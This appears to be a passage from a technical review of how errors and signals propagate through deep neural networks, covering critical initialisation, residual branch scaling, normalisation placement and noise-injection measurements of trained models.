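E stands for the average over the Gaussian values of h. The typical gain is √χ. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, derived this factor and found that networks with 1,000 neurons per layer followed the theory closely. Physicists' names for the regimes are still common in this literature:

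| χ | Regime | Older name | Two nearby inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Attenuating | Ordered phase | Converge |
| 1 | Critical | Edge of chaos | Keep their distance |
| Above 1 | Exploding | Chaotic phase | Separate |

The older names refer to two different inputs instead of an input and its disturbed copy, but the calculation is the same. Attenuation therefore has a drawback, because a network that shrinks every small error also shrinks the small differences that distinguish one input from another.

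### ReLU networks

The slope of a ReLU is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. Half the entries of h are positive on average, so E[φ'(h)²] = ½ and χ = σ_w²/2. The critical weight variance is therefore 2, the value used in He initialisation. If the variance is 10% too high, χ is 1.1, and over 50 layers the squared error grows by a factor of 1.1^50 ≈ 117 and the error itself by a factor of 10.8.

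The hidden state grows by the same factor as the error. A ReLU also halves the average square of its input, so without biases each layer multiplies the squared size of the hidden state by σ_w²/2. After 50 layers the hidden state is also 10.8 times as large, so the relative error has not changed. No choice of σ_w² can change the relative error, because multiplying all the weights of a bias-free ReLU network by a constant rescales the hidden states and the errors equally. The growth matters only if the numbers become too large for the computer to store. At χ = 1.1, this takes about 930 layers in the 32-bit format if the squared size starts at 1.

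When χ is below one, biases keep the hidden state from shrinking to zero while the error continues to shrink, so the relative error falls.

Labatie (2019), in *Characterizing Well-Behaved vs. Pathological Deep Neural Networks*, found that in wide random ReLU networks, the ratio of the error to the spread of hidden states across inputs always rises with depth. It rises because the ReLU shrinks large differences between inputs proportionally more than small errors. Values that are far apart are more often on opposite sides of zero, and the ReLU cuts off the negative part. In a test with 200 layers, however, the increase per layer soon became very small.

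### Tanh networks

The older activation function tanh squashes every number into the range from −1 to 1, so the hidden state cannot grow without limit. Poole and colleagues found that the hidden state's size often settles within four layers. The slope of tanh is 1 at zero and close to 0 for large inputs, so χ depends on the size at which the hidden state settles. The critical weight variance therefore depends on the biases. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026) reports a critical weight variance of 1 without biases and 1.95 for a bias variance of 0.09.

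Once the size of the hidden state has settled, absolute and relative error grow at the same rate. At χ = 1.1, a tanh network multiplies a small relative error by 10.8 over 50 layers, but a bias-free ReLU network leaves it unchanged. The error in the tanh network stops growing when the disturbed and undisturbed hidden states reach a fixed correlation, which is zero for very large weights.

Even at χ = 1, a tanh network preserves only small differences. Let ε be one minus the correlation between two hidden states, which is half the squared relative error. Caesar gives the recursion

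ε(l+1) = χ·ε(l) − κ·ε(l)²

where κ depends on the curvature of the activation function. At χ = 1, this makes ε after L layers roughly ε(0)/(1 + κ·ε(0)·L). With κ = 1/16 and 32 layers, an initial ε of 0.5 falls to 0.25, but an ε of 0.001 hardly changes.

### Depth scales and gradients

When χ is below one, the squared error after l layers is proportional to χ^l, or e^(−l/ξ), with

ξ = −1/ln χ

The *depth scale* is the number of layers over which the squared error falls by a factor of e, about 2.7. It is 9.5 layers at χ = 0.9 and 99.5 at χ = 0.99, and becomes infinite at the critical point.

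The same factor, χ, also affects training. A network learns from gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect the mistakes in the output. Gradients travel backwards through the same slopes and the transposes of the same weight matrices, so each layer also multiplies their squared size by χ. They vanish in early layers if χ is below one and explode if it is above one. *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) confirmed this in random networks with 240 layers.

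Schoenholz and colleagues also trained tanh networks of 10 to 300 layers to classify images and found that training worked up to a depth of about six depth scales. At that depth, an ordered network has reduced the squared difference between two inputs by a factor of about 400, and the difference itself by a factor of about 20. In the chaotic phase, the relevant depth scale is instead the number of layers over which two inputs approach their fixed correlation. The factor of six is an empirical fit, and the researchers had no explanation for it.

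In networks of moderate depth, the exact weight variance matters little. *If dropout limits trainable depth, does critical initialisation still matter?* (Pretorius, Eloff and colleagues, 2019) compared over 12,000 trained ReLU networks with at most 20 layers. A wide range of weight variances around the critical one gave statistically indistinguishable results, and only extreme values did worse. This fits the theory, since a χ of 1.1 multiplies the error by only 2.6 over 20 layers.

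In Caesar's experiments with narrow tanh networks on handwritten digits, the weight variance mattered much more at greater depth. A variance of 2, which is in the chaotic phase for tanh without biases, gave 94% accuracy with 32 layers but only 57% with 96 layers. Critical networks reached 95% and 89% at those depths, though part of their advantage came from a better-scaled first layer. With a variance of 1/3, χ is at most 1/3, so 32 layers shrink squared differences by a factor of at least 10^15. Those networks reached 11% accuracy, no better than always guessing the same digit.

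### Fresh noise

Researchers in 2018 and 2019 studied networks with noise added at every layer. This work is now mainly of historical interest because it covers plain networks, and most deep networks today have residual connections and normalisation. *Critical initialisation for deep signal propagation in noisy rectifier neural networks* (Pretorius, Van Biljon and colleagues, 2018) studies noise that engineers inject during training to stop a network from memorising its data.

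Suppose first that each layer adds independent noise of variance v to every number it passes on. Let q be the average squared entry of h. In a ReLU network,

q(l+1) = σ_w²·(q(l)/2 + v) + σ_b²

At σ_w² = 2 and without biases, q rises by 2v per layer, as in the critical recursion for independent errors. Below σ_w² = 2, the equation of Pretorius and colleagues gives q a finite limit, so their conclusion that the signal always explodes with additive noise is too strong. At σ_w² = 1.8 and v = 1, q levels off at 18. But the part of q that comes from the input shrinks by 10% per layer, and only 0.5% of it is left after 50 layers. No weight variance both preserves the input and keeps the noise finite, which is consistent with their other conclusion, that no critical initialisation exists with additive noise. In tanh networks, additive noise only shifts the size at which the hidden state settles.

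Multiplicative noise multiplies each number by a random factor with mean one. If the factor's average square is μ, each ReLU layer multiplies q by σ_w²·μ/2, and the critical weight variance becomes 2/μ. *Dropout* sets randomly chosen neurons to zero and scales up the others to compensate. If it keeps 60% of the neurons, μ is 1/0.6 and the critical variance is 1.2. With the usual variance of 2, q would grow by a factor of about 10^11 over 50 layers. Floating-point rounding is also roughly multiplicative, but the relative error in FP16 is at most about 0.0005, so μ differs from one by less than a millionth.

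The corrected weight variance preserves the size of the hidden state but not all the information in it. Two runs on the same input receive different noise, so they drift apart, and differences between inputs fade over a finite depth even at the critical variance. Schoenholz and colleagues found that dropping 1% of the neurons limited the trainable depth of tanh networks to about 100 layers. Pretorius and colleagues also predicted that gradients would vanish at the corrected variance, but their backward equation omits the noise factor. *Dropout Universality* (Fernandez Sarmiento, 2026) includes this factor, and the squared gradient then keeps its size.

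Fernandez Sarmiento also worked out how the depth scale depends on the noise. Let f be the amount by which one layer's noise reduces the correlation between two identical hidden states. For weak noise at the critical point, the depth scale is proportional to f^(−1/2) for smooth activation functions such as tanh and to f^(−1/3) for ReLU. Making f a hundred times smaller lengthens the depth scale tenfold for tanh but only 4.6-fold for ReLU.

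In a critical tanh network, the squared error ε eventually levels off. At each layer, the noise adds f to ε and the curvature removes κ·ε², so ε approaches √(f/κ). With κ = 1/16 and f = 10^−6, this limit is 0.004, and ε takes several thousand layers to reach it. At ordinary depths, ε still grows almost linearly.

### Quantised activations

Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2019), in *A Mean Field Theory of Quantized Deep Networks*, asked how deep a network can be if each neuron's output can take only N different values. The activation function is then a staircase. A small error usually has no effect, but if it moves a neuron's input across a step, the output changes by the full height of the step. If the error is ten times smaller, it crosses a step about a tenth as often, but the jumps stay the same size. The squared error in the output therefore falls only about tenfold while the squared error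 in the input falls a hundredfold, so the gain keeps growing as the error shrinks.

For this reason, two almost identical inputs always separate, and no weight variance makes the network critical. All pairs of inputs approach the same fixed correlation below one, so the network gradually loses information about how similar they were at the start. For evenly spaced levels and the best possible weight variance, Blumenfeld and colleagues obtained a depth scale of about ½(N + 1)^1.82. Taking six depth scales as the limit for training gives a maximum depth of about 3(N + 1)^1.82.

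| Bits per activation | Levels | Depth scale | Maximum trainable depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.2 | 13 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 56 |
| 4 | 16 | 87 | 520 |
| 8 | 256 | 12,000 | 73,000 |

The first row uses the exact result for two levels, since the formula is an approximation for large N. Doubling the number of levels allows about 3.5 times as many layers. In tests on handwritten digits, networks up to about four depth scales deep reached high accuracy early in training, and those deeper than about six appeared untrainable.

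These limits apply to training a plain network from scratch with quantised activations. They do not determine whether a network trained at full precision would still work after rounding. Blumenfeld and colleagues note that residual connections might allow deeper networks.

### Finite width and trained weights

The theory is exact only for infinitely wide layers. In a real network, the gain fluctuates from layer to layer, and the average squared error can stay constant while the error shrinks in most networks, because a few networks with very large errors keep the average up. Caesar calculated the average logarithm of the squared gain, which is twice the Lyapunov exponent, as

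2λ = ln χ + a/N

For tanh with a bias variance of 0.05, a is −1.68. At χ = 1, a typical network with 64 neurons per layer therefore shrinks the squared error by a factor of 14 over 100 layers. With 768 neurons, the width of GPT-2 Small, the factor is 1.2. Making a typical network critical requires raising the weight variance by about 8/N. The same effect occurs in ReLU networks. *Optimal Initialization in Depth* (2026) proves that He initialisation gives a negative Lyapunov exponent in narrow networks and an exponent of zero only at infinite width.

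χ does not limit the worst-case gain either. In a wide ReLU layer with He initialisation, the typical gain is 1, but the largest gain for a small error is about 1 + √2, or 2.4, by a standard result on random matrices. A critical network can therefore still be vulnerable to deliberately chosen errors.

The theory's most serious limitation is that it describes networks before training. The derivation of χ assumes that the weights are independent and have mean zero, so the cross-terms cancel. Training adjusts the weights together to fit the data, so the cross-terms may no longer cancel, and the errors that matter may not point in random directions. A network that starts at χ = 1 can end up in any of the three regimes, and the only way to find out which is to measure the trained network.

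## Random networks with residual connections and normalisation

A plain random network shrinks or amplifies errors depending on its weight variance. When every layer has a residual connection, random branches can only increase the average error, unless the network also normalises the residual stream itself. How fast the error grows depends on the branch scale and the kind of normalisation. The gains in this section are typical values for untrained networks, except for worst-case bounds given for comparison.

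### The typical gain of a residual layer

The squared size of the error e + Je that leaves a residual layer, with J again the Jacobian of the scaled branch, is

|e + Je|² = |e|² + |Je|² + 2 e·Je

Let r now be the typical gain of the branch, so that |Je|² is r²·|e|² on average. If the weights of the branch are random, with mean zero and independent of the inherited error, Je points along e as often as against it, and the cross-term averages to zero. The typical gain of the layer is then

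g = √(1 + r²)

For small r this is about 1 + r²/2, much closer to one than the worst-case bound of 1 + r. Suppose each of 100 branches scales every direction by 0.1, so its typical and worst-case gains are equal. The typical growth through the network is 1.01^50, or about 1.64, while the worst-case bound is 1.1^100, or about 13,800. If the factor is 0.01, the typical growth is about 1.005 and the bound is about 2.7.

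### Why a residual connection is not enough

The gain √(1 + r²) is above one for every branch that responds to errors. At r = 1 it is √2, so 100 layers enlarge an error by a factor of 2^50, about 10^15. This value of r is realistic, because ReLU layers with He initialisation have it. A plain stack of these layers is critical, but adding residual connections without changing the weights makes errors explode.

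Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, calculated this growth for fully connected residual networks without normalisation. Their ReLU branches have two weight matrices, one on each side of the activation function. With weight variances of 1.69 and 1.5, the squared gain per layer is 1 + ½·1.69·1.5, or 2.27. A squared size that starts at 1 would then exceed the 32-bit floating-point range after about 108 layers, and the simulated networks overflowed after around 100. The hidden state grows as fast as a small error, so the error's relative size barely changes. Larger differences between inputs shrink relative to the hidden state, and one minus the correlation of two inputs falls as 1/l² with depth l.

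*Exploding and Vanishing Gradients in Deep Neural Networks* (Borkar, 2026) uses ergodic theory, which studies the long-run averages of random processes. Furstenberg and Kifer proved that, in a product of independent random matrices, the average log gain of an error approaches one of a few fixed values as the number of matrices grows. The value depends on the error's initial direction, and the possible values make up the Lyapunov spectrum. Borkar argues that adding the identity to every matrix moves the spectrum closer to that of the identity, whose values are all zero.

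This is right for small branches. At r = 0.1, a plain random network has an exponent of ln 0.1, or −2.30, and a residual one has ½ ln 1.01, or 0.005. But at r = 1, the residual connection raises the exponent from 0 to 0.35. In wide random networks, it brings the exponent closer to zero only if r is below about 0.79. The last inequality in Borkar's proof would mean that a residual connection always lowers the exponent, but at r = 0.1 it raises it. The proof also assumes that the hidden state settles to a limit as depth increases, while a residual stream keeps changing as long as the branches add to it. The theorem is therefore best read as a qualitative statement that residual connections keep errors and gradients from vanishing when the branches are small.

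### Choosing the branch scale

One way to limit the growth is to multiply each branch by a small factor s. If an unscaled branch has a typical gain of b, then r = s·b, and L layers multiply the error by (1 + s²b²)^(L/2). With s = 1/√L, this approaches e^(b²/2) as L grows, which is 1.65 for b = 1. If s shrinks more slowly with depth, the error still grows without limit. With s = L^(−1/4) and b = 1, it grows by a factor of 117 over 100 layers and by about 5.8 million over 1,000. With s = 1/L, the growth factor approaches one, but a very deep random network then leaves its input almost unchanged.

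Marion, Fermanian and colleagues (*Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime*, 2025) proved that 1/√L is the only useful power of L for scaling residual branches with independent random weights. Larger factors make the hidden state explode, and smaller ones leave it almost equal to the input. The result holds for layers of finite width.

The square root comes from how paths through the network add up. An error can pass through the residual connection at every layer, or through one branch, or through several in succession. With 100 layers there are 100 paths through exactly one branch, 4,950 through exactly two, and 2^100 in total. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, attribute the explosion of deep residual networks without normalisation to this number of paths. They derive a branch scale of 1/L, which turns the sum over all single-branch paths into an average and also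 limits the contribution of longer paths.

That scale is small enough even if all the paths contribute in the same direction. With b = 1 and s = 0.1, an error that passes through two branches arrives at a hundredth of its original size. If the contributions of the 4,950 two-branch paths all pointed in the same direction, they would add up to 49.5 times the original error. When the branches have independent weights, the contributions are nearly perpendicular and their squared lengths add, so the total is only √4,950 · 0.01, or 0.70 times the original error. A scale of 1/√L is then small enough, and Dherin and Munn themselves got better test accuracy from trained networks with scales near 1/√L than with 1/L.

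The paths do agree if the network uses the same weights again and again. Looped transformers do this, running one stack of layers several times to gain depth without storing more weights. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-μP*, analyse the simplest case, a linear branch with one random matrix W that the network applies N times. A path through the third and seventh branches now multiplies the error by W², and so does a path through the twentieth and sixtieth. All paths with the same number of branches therefore give exactly the same vector, and their sizes add. The squared growth is

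the sum over m from 0 to N of (the number of paths through m branches)²·s^(2m)

whereas for independent weights the number of paths enters unsquared and the sum is (1 + s²)^N. For 100 repetitions at s = 0.1, the error grows by a factor of about 4,300, compared with 1.64 for 100 independent layers. At s = 0.01 the factor is 1.5, so a scale of 1/N again keeps the growth finite.

Wang and colleagues checked this in untrained pre-norm transformers built from stacks of 12 layers. When every stack had its own weights, the updates of successive stacks were nearly perpendicular. When the model repeated one stack, all the updates were positively correlated, and only scaling them by 1/N kept the residual stream from growing with the number of repetitions. For L different layers repeated N times, they recommend scaling the updates by 1/(N·√L).

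Weights can also be correlated without being identical. Marion and colleagues show that if the weights change smoothly from one layer to the next, the right scale is 1/L, and a very deep network then behaves like a differential equation. In their experiments, weights of intermediate smoothness needed scales between 1/L and 1/√L. Choosing a scale for trained networks is therefore harder, because training can correlate initially independent weights.

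### Branches that saturate

Yang and Schoenholz showed that errors in a residual network with tanh activations can grow more slowly than exponentially even without a branch scale. Once the residual stream is large, most of the branch's neurons are close to their limits of −1 and 1, and each layer adds an update of about the same size. The squared size of the stream then grows in proportion to depth.

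A neuron near its limit barely responds to an error. Only neurons with inputs close to zero pass errors on, and as the stream grows to a size of about √l, the share of such neurons falls as 1/√l. The squared gain of layer l is therefore

1 + c/√l

for some constant c that depends on the weights. Since the terms c/√l add up to about 2c√l, the squared error grows roughly as e^(2c√l) and the error itself as e^(c√l). Mathematicians call this a *stretched exponential*. If 100 layers enlarge an error tenfold, 400 layers enlarge it about a hundredfold, where a constant gain would enlarge it ten thousandfold.

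Doshi, He and Gromov (2021), in *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks using Partial Jacobians*, named this regime "subcritical". The name is misleading because it suggests that errors shrink. In a subcritical network, every layer has a gain above one, and although the gain gets closer to one with depth, the error still grows faster than any power of depth.

The theory also matched some results after training. Yang and Schoenholz trained tanh residual networks of different depths to recognise handwritten digits. In their formula, the growth factor depends on the weight variance multiplied by the depth, so deeper networks should need smaller weights. In the simpler of their two architectures, the largest weight variance that still gave the best accuracy was about 170 divided by the number of layers, or 1.7 for 100 layers and 0.57 for 300. The most accurate ReLU networks,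 however, had growth just short of causing numerical overflow, apparently because strong growth also separates different inputs.

### Pre-norm and the power law

Pre-norm slows the growth further, to a power of depth. Normalisation gives each branch an input whose entries have a root-mean-square of 1, however large the residual stream has become. A random branch therefore adds an update with the same average squared entry, B, at every layer. The updates are independent, so their squares add, and after l layers the average squared entry of the stream is

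q(l) = q(0) + B·l

An error in the stream goes through the same normalisation, which divides it by √q(l) before it reaches the branch. Let A be the squared typical gain of the branch for an error in its normalised input. The response of the branch to an error in the stream then has a squared gain of A/q(l), and the squared gain of the whole layer is

1 + A/(q(0) + B·l)

The early layers amplify errors as strongly as they would without normalisation, but the later ones amplify them less and less. If A, B and q(0) are all 1, the squared gains of the layers are 2, 3/2, 4/3 and so on, and their product over L layers is L + 1. After 100 layers, the squared error has grown by a factor of 101 and the error by a factor of about 10. With a constant gain of √2, the error would have grown by a factor of about 10^15.

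For other values, the squared error grows roughly as l^(A/B). Under this power law, doubling the depth multiplies the error by the same factor, √2 in this example, whether the network grows from 10 layers to 20 or from 500 to 1,000.

The relative error grows even more slowly, because the stream grows as √l. If A = B, as in ReLU branches without biases, the relative error does not grow. For the activation function erf, which closely resembles tanh, A/B is 1.23 without biases, and 100 layers raise the relative error by a factor of only about 1.7. Biases add to B but not to A, so they slow the growth or turn it into a slow decline.

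An error introduced partway through the network passes only through the later layers, where the gain is closer to one. In the example with A = B = 1, an error from layer l grows by a factor of √((L + 1)/(l + 1)) by the output. If each of the 100 layers adds an independent error of size 1, the final error is about 21, or about twice what it would be at a gain of exactly one.

### Critical at any initialisation

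Labatie derived a power law in a different way, for networks with residual connections and batch normalisation. Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's values across many inputs instead of rescaling one hidden state. Without residual connections, the error relative to the spread of hidden states across inputs grew exponentially in networks of 200 layers. The hidden states of different inputs come to vary mainly along a few directions, while the error stays distributed over all directions. Batch normalisation shrinks the directions with a large spread and enlarges those with a small spread, so the error grows relative to the differences between inputs.

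With residual connections, each branch still amplifies the relative error, but the output of the branch at layer l makes up only about 1/(l + 1) of the squared size of the stream. Labatie calls this dilution. Dilution makes a residual network of depth l behave like a plain one whose depth is proportional to ln l, which is 6.2 for 500 layers. In simulated networks with 500 residual layers, the relative error followed a power law in depth, as predicted.

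Doshi and colleagues cover these cases with one theory. Its main quantity, the averaged partial Jacobian norm, is the square of the typical gain between any two layers of the same width. They call a network critical if this quantity stays finite or follows a power law. A critical network can therefore still enlarge errors, although the gain of each layer approaches one.

They also let the residual connection have a strength μ, by which it multiplies the hidden state before the branch adds its update. In very wide networks that normalise the input of each branch, the depth scale, here for growth as well as decay, is

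ξ = 1/|ln((1 − μ²)·A/B + μ²)|

With erf activations and no biases, ξ is 4.9 layers without a residual connection (μ = 0) and 24 layers at μ = 0.9. At μ = 1, the first term disappears, so the logarithm is zero and ξ is infinite for any A and B. Networks with normalised branches and a full-strength residual connection are therefore critical at any initialisation, and the weight variance does not need tuning to avoid exponential growth.

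Without normalisation, a full-strength residual connection keeps the squared gain above one for any nonzero weights. Growth is exponential only if the gain stays a fixed distance above one, as it does for ReLU. Doshi and colleagues infer exponential growth from the gain being above one, but their theorem for erf gives slower, stretched-exponential growth.

Fully connected networks with 50 normalised residual layers, trained on small images of clothing, learned well at every weight and bias variance tried. An image classifier with 100 blocks also trained well from varied initialisations at μ = 1, but at μ = 0.5 it trained well only near the critical variance.

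*Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (Alekseev, 2026) extended the theory to transformers. Attention in an untrained transformer gives all tokens nearly the same weight, so it adds an average over the tokens to the stream. Independent errors at different tokens mostly cancel in this average. Attention therefore makes the stream grow, raising B, without adding much error. In a pre-norm transformer, this limits the exponent of the squared error to 1, and the relative error does not grow with depth.

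With the usual initial weights of a vision transformer (a transformer that treats patches of an image as tokens), Alekseev's formula gives an exponent of 2/3. Each doubling of depth enlarges the error by 26% and the stream by 41%. The squared gains measured on real images were typically within a factor of 1.25 of the theory in the middle and late blocks of a vision transformer with 128 blocks, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. The calculation assumes that errors at different tokens are independent, so it doesn't cover an error shared by all tokens, which the averaging would not reduce.

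### Post-norm

In a post-norm network, every layer starts from a hidden state with a root-mean-square entry of 1. The branch raises the squared error by a factor of 1 + A and the squared size of the hidden state by a factor of 1 + B. Normalisation then divides both by 1 + B. The squared gain is

(1 + A)/(1 + B)

at every layer. A pre-norm network whose stream starts at size 1 has the same relative gain in its first layer, but there the effect of the branch fades as the stream grows. In a post-norm network it never fades, so any difference between A and B compounds exponentially. The following table gives the relative error after 100 layers, starting from 1, for B = 1.

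| Squared gain of the branch, A | Pre-norm | Post-norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 6 × 10⁸ |

Gradients follow the same gains backwards, and *SiameseNorm* (2026) accordingly describes them as liable to either vanish or explode in deep post-norm transformers.

Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, argue that the main danger is vanishing gradients. They follow the part of the gradient that passes only through the residual connections. If each layer's update is as large as the hidden state, their sum is √2 times as large, so normalisation divides this part of the gradient by √2 at each layer, or by 2^(L/2) over L layers. After 100 layers, less than a millionth of a billionth of it remains.

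This is not the gain of the whole network, because the branches also pass on gradients and errors. When A = B, the branches offset the loss exactly. In a transformer they probably don't, since attention adds a large update but responds weakly to independent errors at different tokens. If the attention update is as large as the hidden state and passes on none of the error, the squared gain of the attention part is ½, and the feed-forward part, with A = B, does not offset that loss. The error then still shrinks by √2 per block, but each block contains two of the layers that Chen and Wei count, so the logarithm of the error falls half as fast per layer.

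As in plain networks, such attenuation also removes useful differences. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) lists vanishing gradients and rank collapse as two characteristic failures of deep post-norm models. In rank collapse, the hidden states of different tokens become nearly alike.

### Transformers without normalisation

Some recent transformers replace their LayerNorm layers with Dynamic Tanh or Dynamic erf, which apply tanh(αh) or erf(αh) to each number separately, where α is a learned parameter. These functions limit the input of the branch much as normalisation does. LayerNorm divides an error by the size of the stream, so the squared response of the branch falls as 1/l. A saturating function instead blocks the error in most neurons and passes it on in the few whose inputs are near zero, so the squared response falls only as 1/√l. Alekseev shows that this leads to the same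 stretched-exponential growth as in tanh residual networks, again called "subcritical".

The starting value of α determines how soon this growth sets in. The blog post *Normalization-free transformers are subcritical* analyses small α in a simpler network without attention. At first α·h is small, so the function is almost a straight line, and the stream and the error grow exponentially at the same slow rate. Once the stream is large enough to saturate the function, the stream's squared size grows linearly and the error grows as a stretched exponential. A smaller α always gives less total growth, but it also makes the updates smaller. With α set so that the updates were about as large as in a pre-norm transformer, gradients grew much more than in the pre-norm model.

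Alekseev trained such vision transformers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Models with Dynamic erf learned more slowly as depth increased and failed beyond a certain depth, which was greater for smaller α. Pre-norm models with the same initial weights learned at about the same rate at every depth tested and tolerated initial weights up to four times as large. An α of 0.1 avoided the instability but slowed learning considerably. Most of these runs lasted only 10 to 20 passes through the data, with one run per setting, so they show where training breaks down but not which model would be better after longer training.

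Gu, Tyrrell and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives*, propose a way to predict such failures before training. They assign each architecture a growth exponent for the forward pass, which is 0 for normalised branches and 1 for branches whose output grows in proportion to their input. A second exponent describes how sensitive the Jacobian is. From the two exponents they calculate a depth at which the network's values are certain not to exceed the largest number the computer can store. This depth drops sharply when the growth exponent rises above 1. In their experiments, removing such faster-than-linear growth stopped two kinds of forecasting and sequence models from diverging, and reducing the sensitivity of attention restored stable training in GPT-2. Some stable networks with a growth exponent of 1 outperformed their normalised counterparts on forecasting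 tasks.

### The cost of weak late layers

Pre-norm reduces error growth by making the stream large compared with each update, but this also limits how much later layers can change the stream. If every update has the same size as the initial stream, the hundredth layer changes the stream by only about 10%. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) concludes from the same calculation that a layer after L others needs an output about √L times as large as theirs to overwrite the stream. Sun and colleagues named the weakness of late layers the "curse of depth" in 2025.

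Training could give the later layers larger weights. But most training methods include weight decay, and *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) argues that it discourages the large outputs that late layers would need. The late layers use as much memory and computation as the early ones, so developers have a reason to make models wider instead of deeper.

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that the loss of language models falls in inverse proportion to depth. It suggests that most layers do similar work and reduce prediction error by averaging, like an ensemble of models, instead of building on each other's results. This is consistent with layers making many small updates to a large residual stream, but it does not prove that normalisation is the cause.

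*LayerRoPE* (2026) trained language models with up to 512 layers to compare normalisation methods. Pre-norm models stopped improving after 256 layers and were worse at 512, though that depth was tested with only one run. Post-norm models diverged at 192 layers and above. Adjusting the learning rate separately for each method did not change the overall pattern. Language models usually have far fewer layers than this, and at ordinary depths the problem is that late layers contribute less than they could.

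A simple repair is LayerNorm scaling, which Sun and colleagues introduced. It divides the normalised input of layer l by √l:

LayerNorm scaling: (1/√l)·LayerNorm(h)

*IMU-1* (2026), a paper on training a small language model, uses this scaling to give deeper layers a proportional effect on the output. In a random network, the scaling instead weakens their relative effect. The scaled updates have squared sizes of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, so the stream grows much more slowly, but the scaling reduces the late updates by a larger factor than it reduces the stream. With ReLU branches and an initial stream of size 1, the hundredth layer changes the stream by about 4%, compared with 10% without the scaling.

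Tests on trained models also cast doubt on LayerNorm scaling. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) compared models at sizes of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. With LayerNorm scaling, intermediate predictions settled at earlier layers than in ordinary pre-norm models, which suggests that the later layers contributed less. Adding layers during training worked better. Models that started with few layers and grew used their later layers more than models trained at full depth from the start. *LayerRoPE* found that LayerNorm scaling performed worse beyond 96 layers.

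Other researchers are returning to post-norm, where every layer acts on a hidden state of the same size. Chen and Wei multiply the hidden state h by the number of layers L before adding the update F and normalising. This is equivalent to scaling the branch by 1/L, because normalisation removes overall size and L·h + F therefore gives the same result as h + F/L. The part of an error that follows the residual connections then shrinks by a factor of only √(1 + 1/L²) per layer, and the total factor approaches one as L grows. They also normalise the input of the branch.

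Their models trained stably with more than 1,000 layers, counting attention and feed-forward parts separately, and outperformed pre-norm models at every depth from 64 to 1,024. The size of each layer's change to the hidden state at initialisation cannot explain this advantage. If each branch's output is as large as its input, a layer in a 100-layer network of this kind changes the hidden state by 1%, which is less than even the last layer of a pre-norm network changes it. The advantage must therefore arise during training, which the theory of random networks does not describe.

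*KiteNorm* (2026) identifies the growing variance of hidden states as a further cause of vanishing gradients in post-norm transformers. It links this growth to rank collapse and adds a training penalty to limit the variance.

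## Noise injected into trained networks

One way to find out how errors grow in a trained network is to inject noise, by adding random numbers of a known size to its weights or hidden states, and measure how much the output changes. The runs with and without noise are otherwise identical, so the noise must have caused the change.

Random-noise tests measure typical behaviour, so a network that passes them may still fail under a deliberately chosen error of the same size. If a hidden state has 768 numbers, an attacker who puts the whole error in the most sensitive direction makes the component in that direction about 28 (√768) times as large as it typically is in a random error of the same size.

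### Total amplification

Tarawneh ran a broad set of these tests, on small networks trained for the purpose and on nine pretrained language models. The noise enters at every weight matrix and at every hidden vector that a matrix multiplies. At noise level η, each entry x_j of such a matrix or vector x becomes

x_j + η·rms(x)·ξ_j

where rms(x) is the root-mean-square of the entries and ξ_j is an independent Gaussian random number with mean zero and variance one. A noise level of 0.1 therefore means a relative error of 10% at every site.

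The *amplification* G is the relative error in the network's final scores divided by η, for very small η. The scores can mislead, however, because adding the same number to all of them leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. Tarawneh's main results therefore use the probabilities themselves:

G = √(2·KL)/η

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

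G combines the fresh errors of all layers with the gains of the later layers they pass through, as in the recursion for independent errors.

Tarawneh's growth law assumes a relative gain of one, so that G² rises by the same amount with each added layer. For a network with D layers and branch scale s,

G² = G₀² + κ·s²·D

where G₀² is the contribution of the first and last layers and κ is a constant that depends on the architecture. Noise inside a branch changes the update by a fixed fraction, and the branch scale multiplies this change by s before it joins the residual stream. The later layers pass it on at the same relative size. Since the errors are independent, their squares add, and D layers contribute in proportion to s²·D. For plain networks, which have no residual connections, s is 1.

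G also predicts how much noise a network can tolerate. Tarawneh defines the tolerable noise level, η_c, as the level at which accuracy has fallen halfway from its noise-free value to that of random guessing. Across 13 architectures trained on images,

η_c ≈ 1.45/G

and the product η_c·G typically varied by about 14%, leaving out one badly trained network. By the definition of G, a product of 1.45 corresponds to a divergence of 1.45²/2, or about 1.05. Networks of very different designs therefore failed at about the same distance between noisy and clean predictions. This distance is an extrapolation from small noise, since most of the networks failed at noise levels between 0.1 and 0.8.

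In Tarawneh's experiments, the decisiveness of a network's predictions had little effect on how much noise it could tolerate. Changing the training labels varied the typical gap between the two highest scores up to fivefold, but the tolerable noise changed by at most 16%.

### Branch scale and residual connections

In the clearest test of the growth law, Tarawneh trained ten fully connected networks at each depth, with 32 neurons per layer, to classify small images of clothing. In plain networks, G² rose by 18.8 per layer, with a 95% interval of 16.4 to 21.3. In residual networks with a fixed branch scale of 1/√8, it rose by 1.10 per layer. With a branch scale of 1/√D, which also keeps errors finite in random networks, it did not rise.

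The two kinds of residual network differ only in their branch scale, which is fixed at 1/√8 in one and set to 1/√D in the other, where D is the number of layers. With 8 layers the scales are equal, so the networks are identical and tolerate the same noise level, 0.38. With 64 layers, the fixed scale is still 0.35 and the other is 0.125. The tolerable noise level fell to 0.20 in the fixed-scale networks and rose slightly, to 0.41, in the others. Both kinds have residual connections, so the connections cannot explain the difference. A comparison with plain networks alone would not have separated the effect of the scale from that of the connections, because it changes both.

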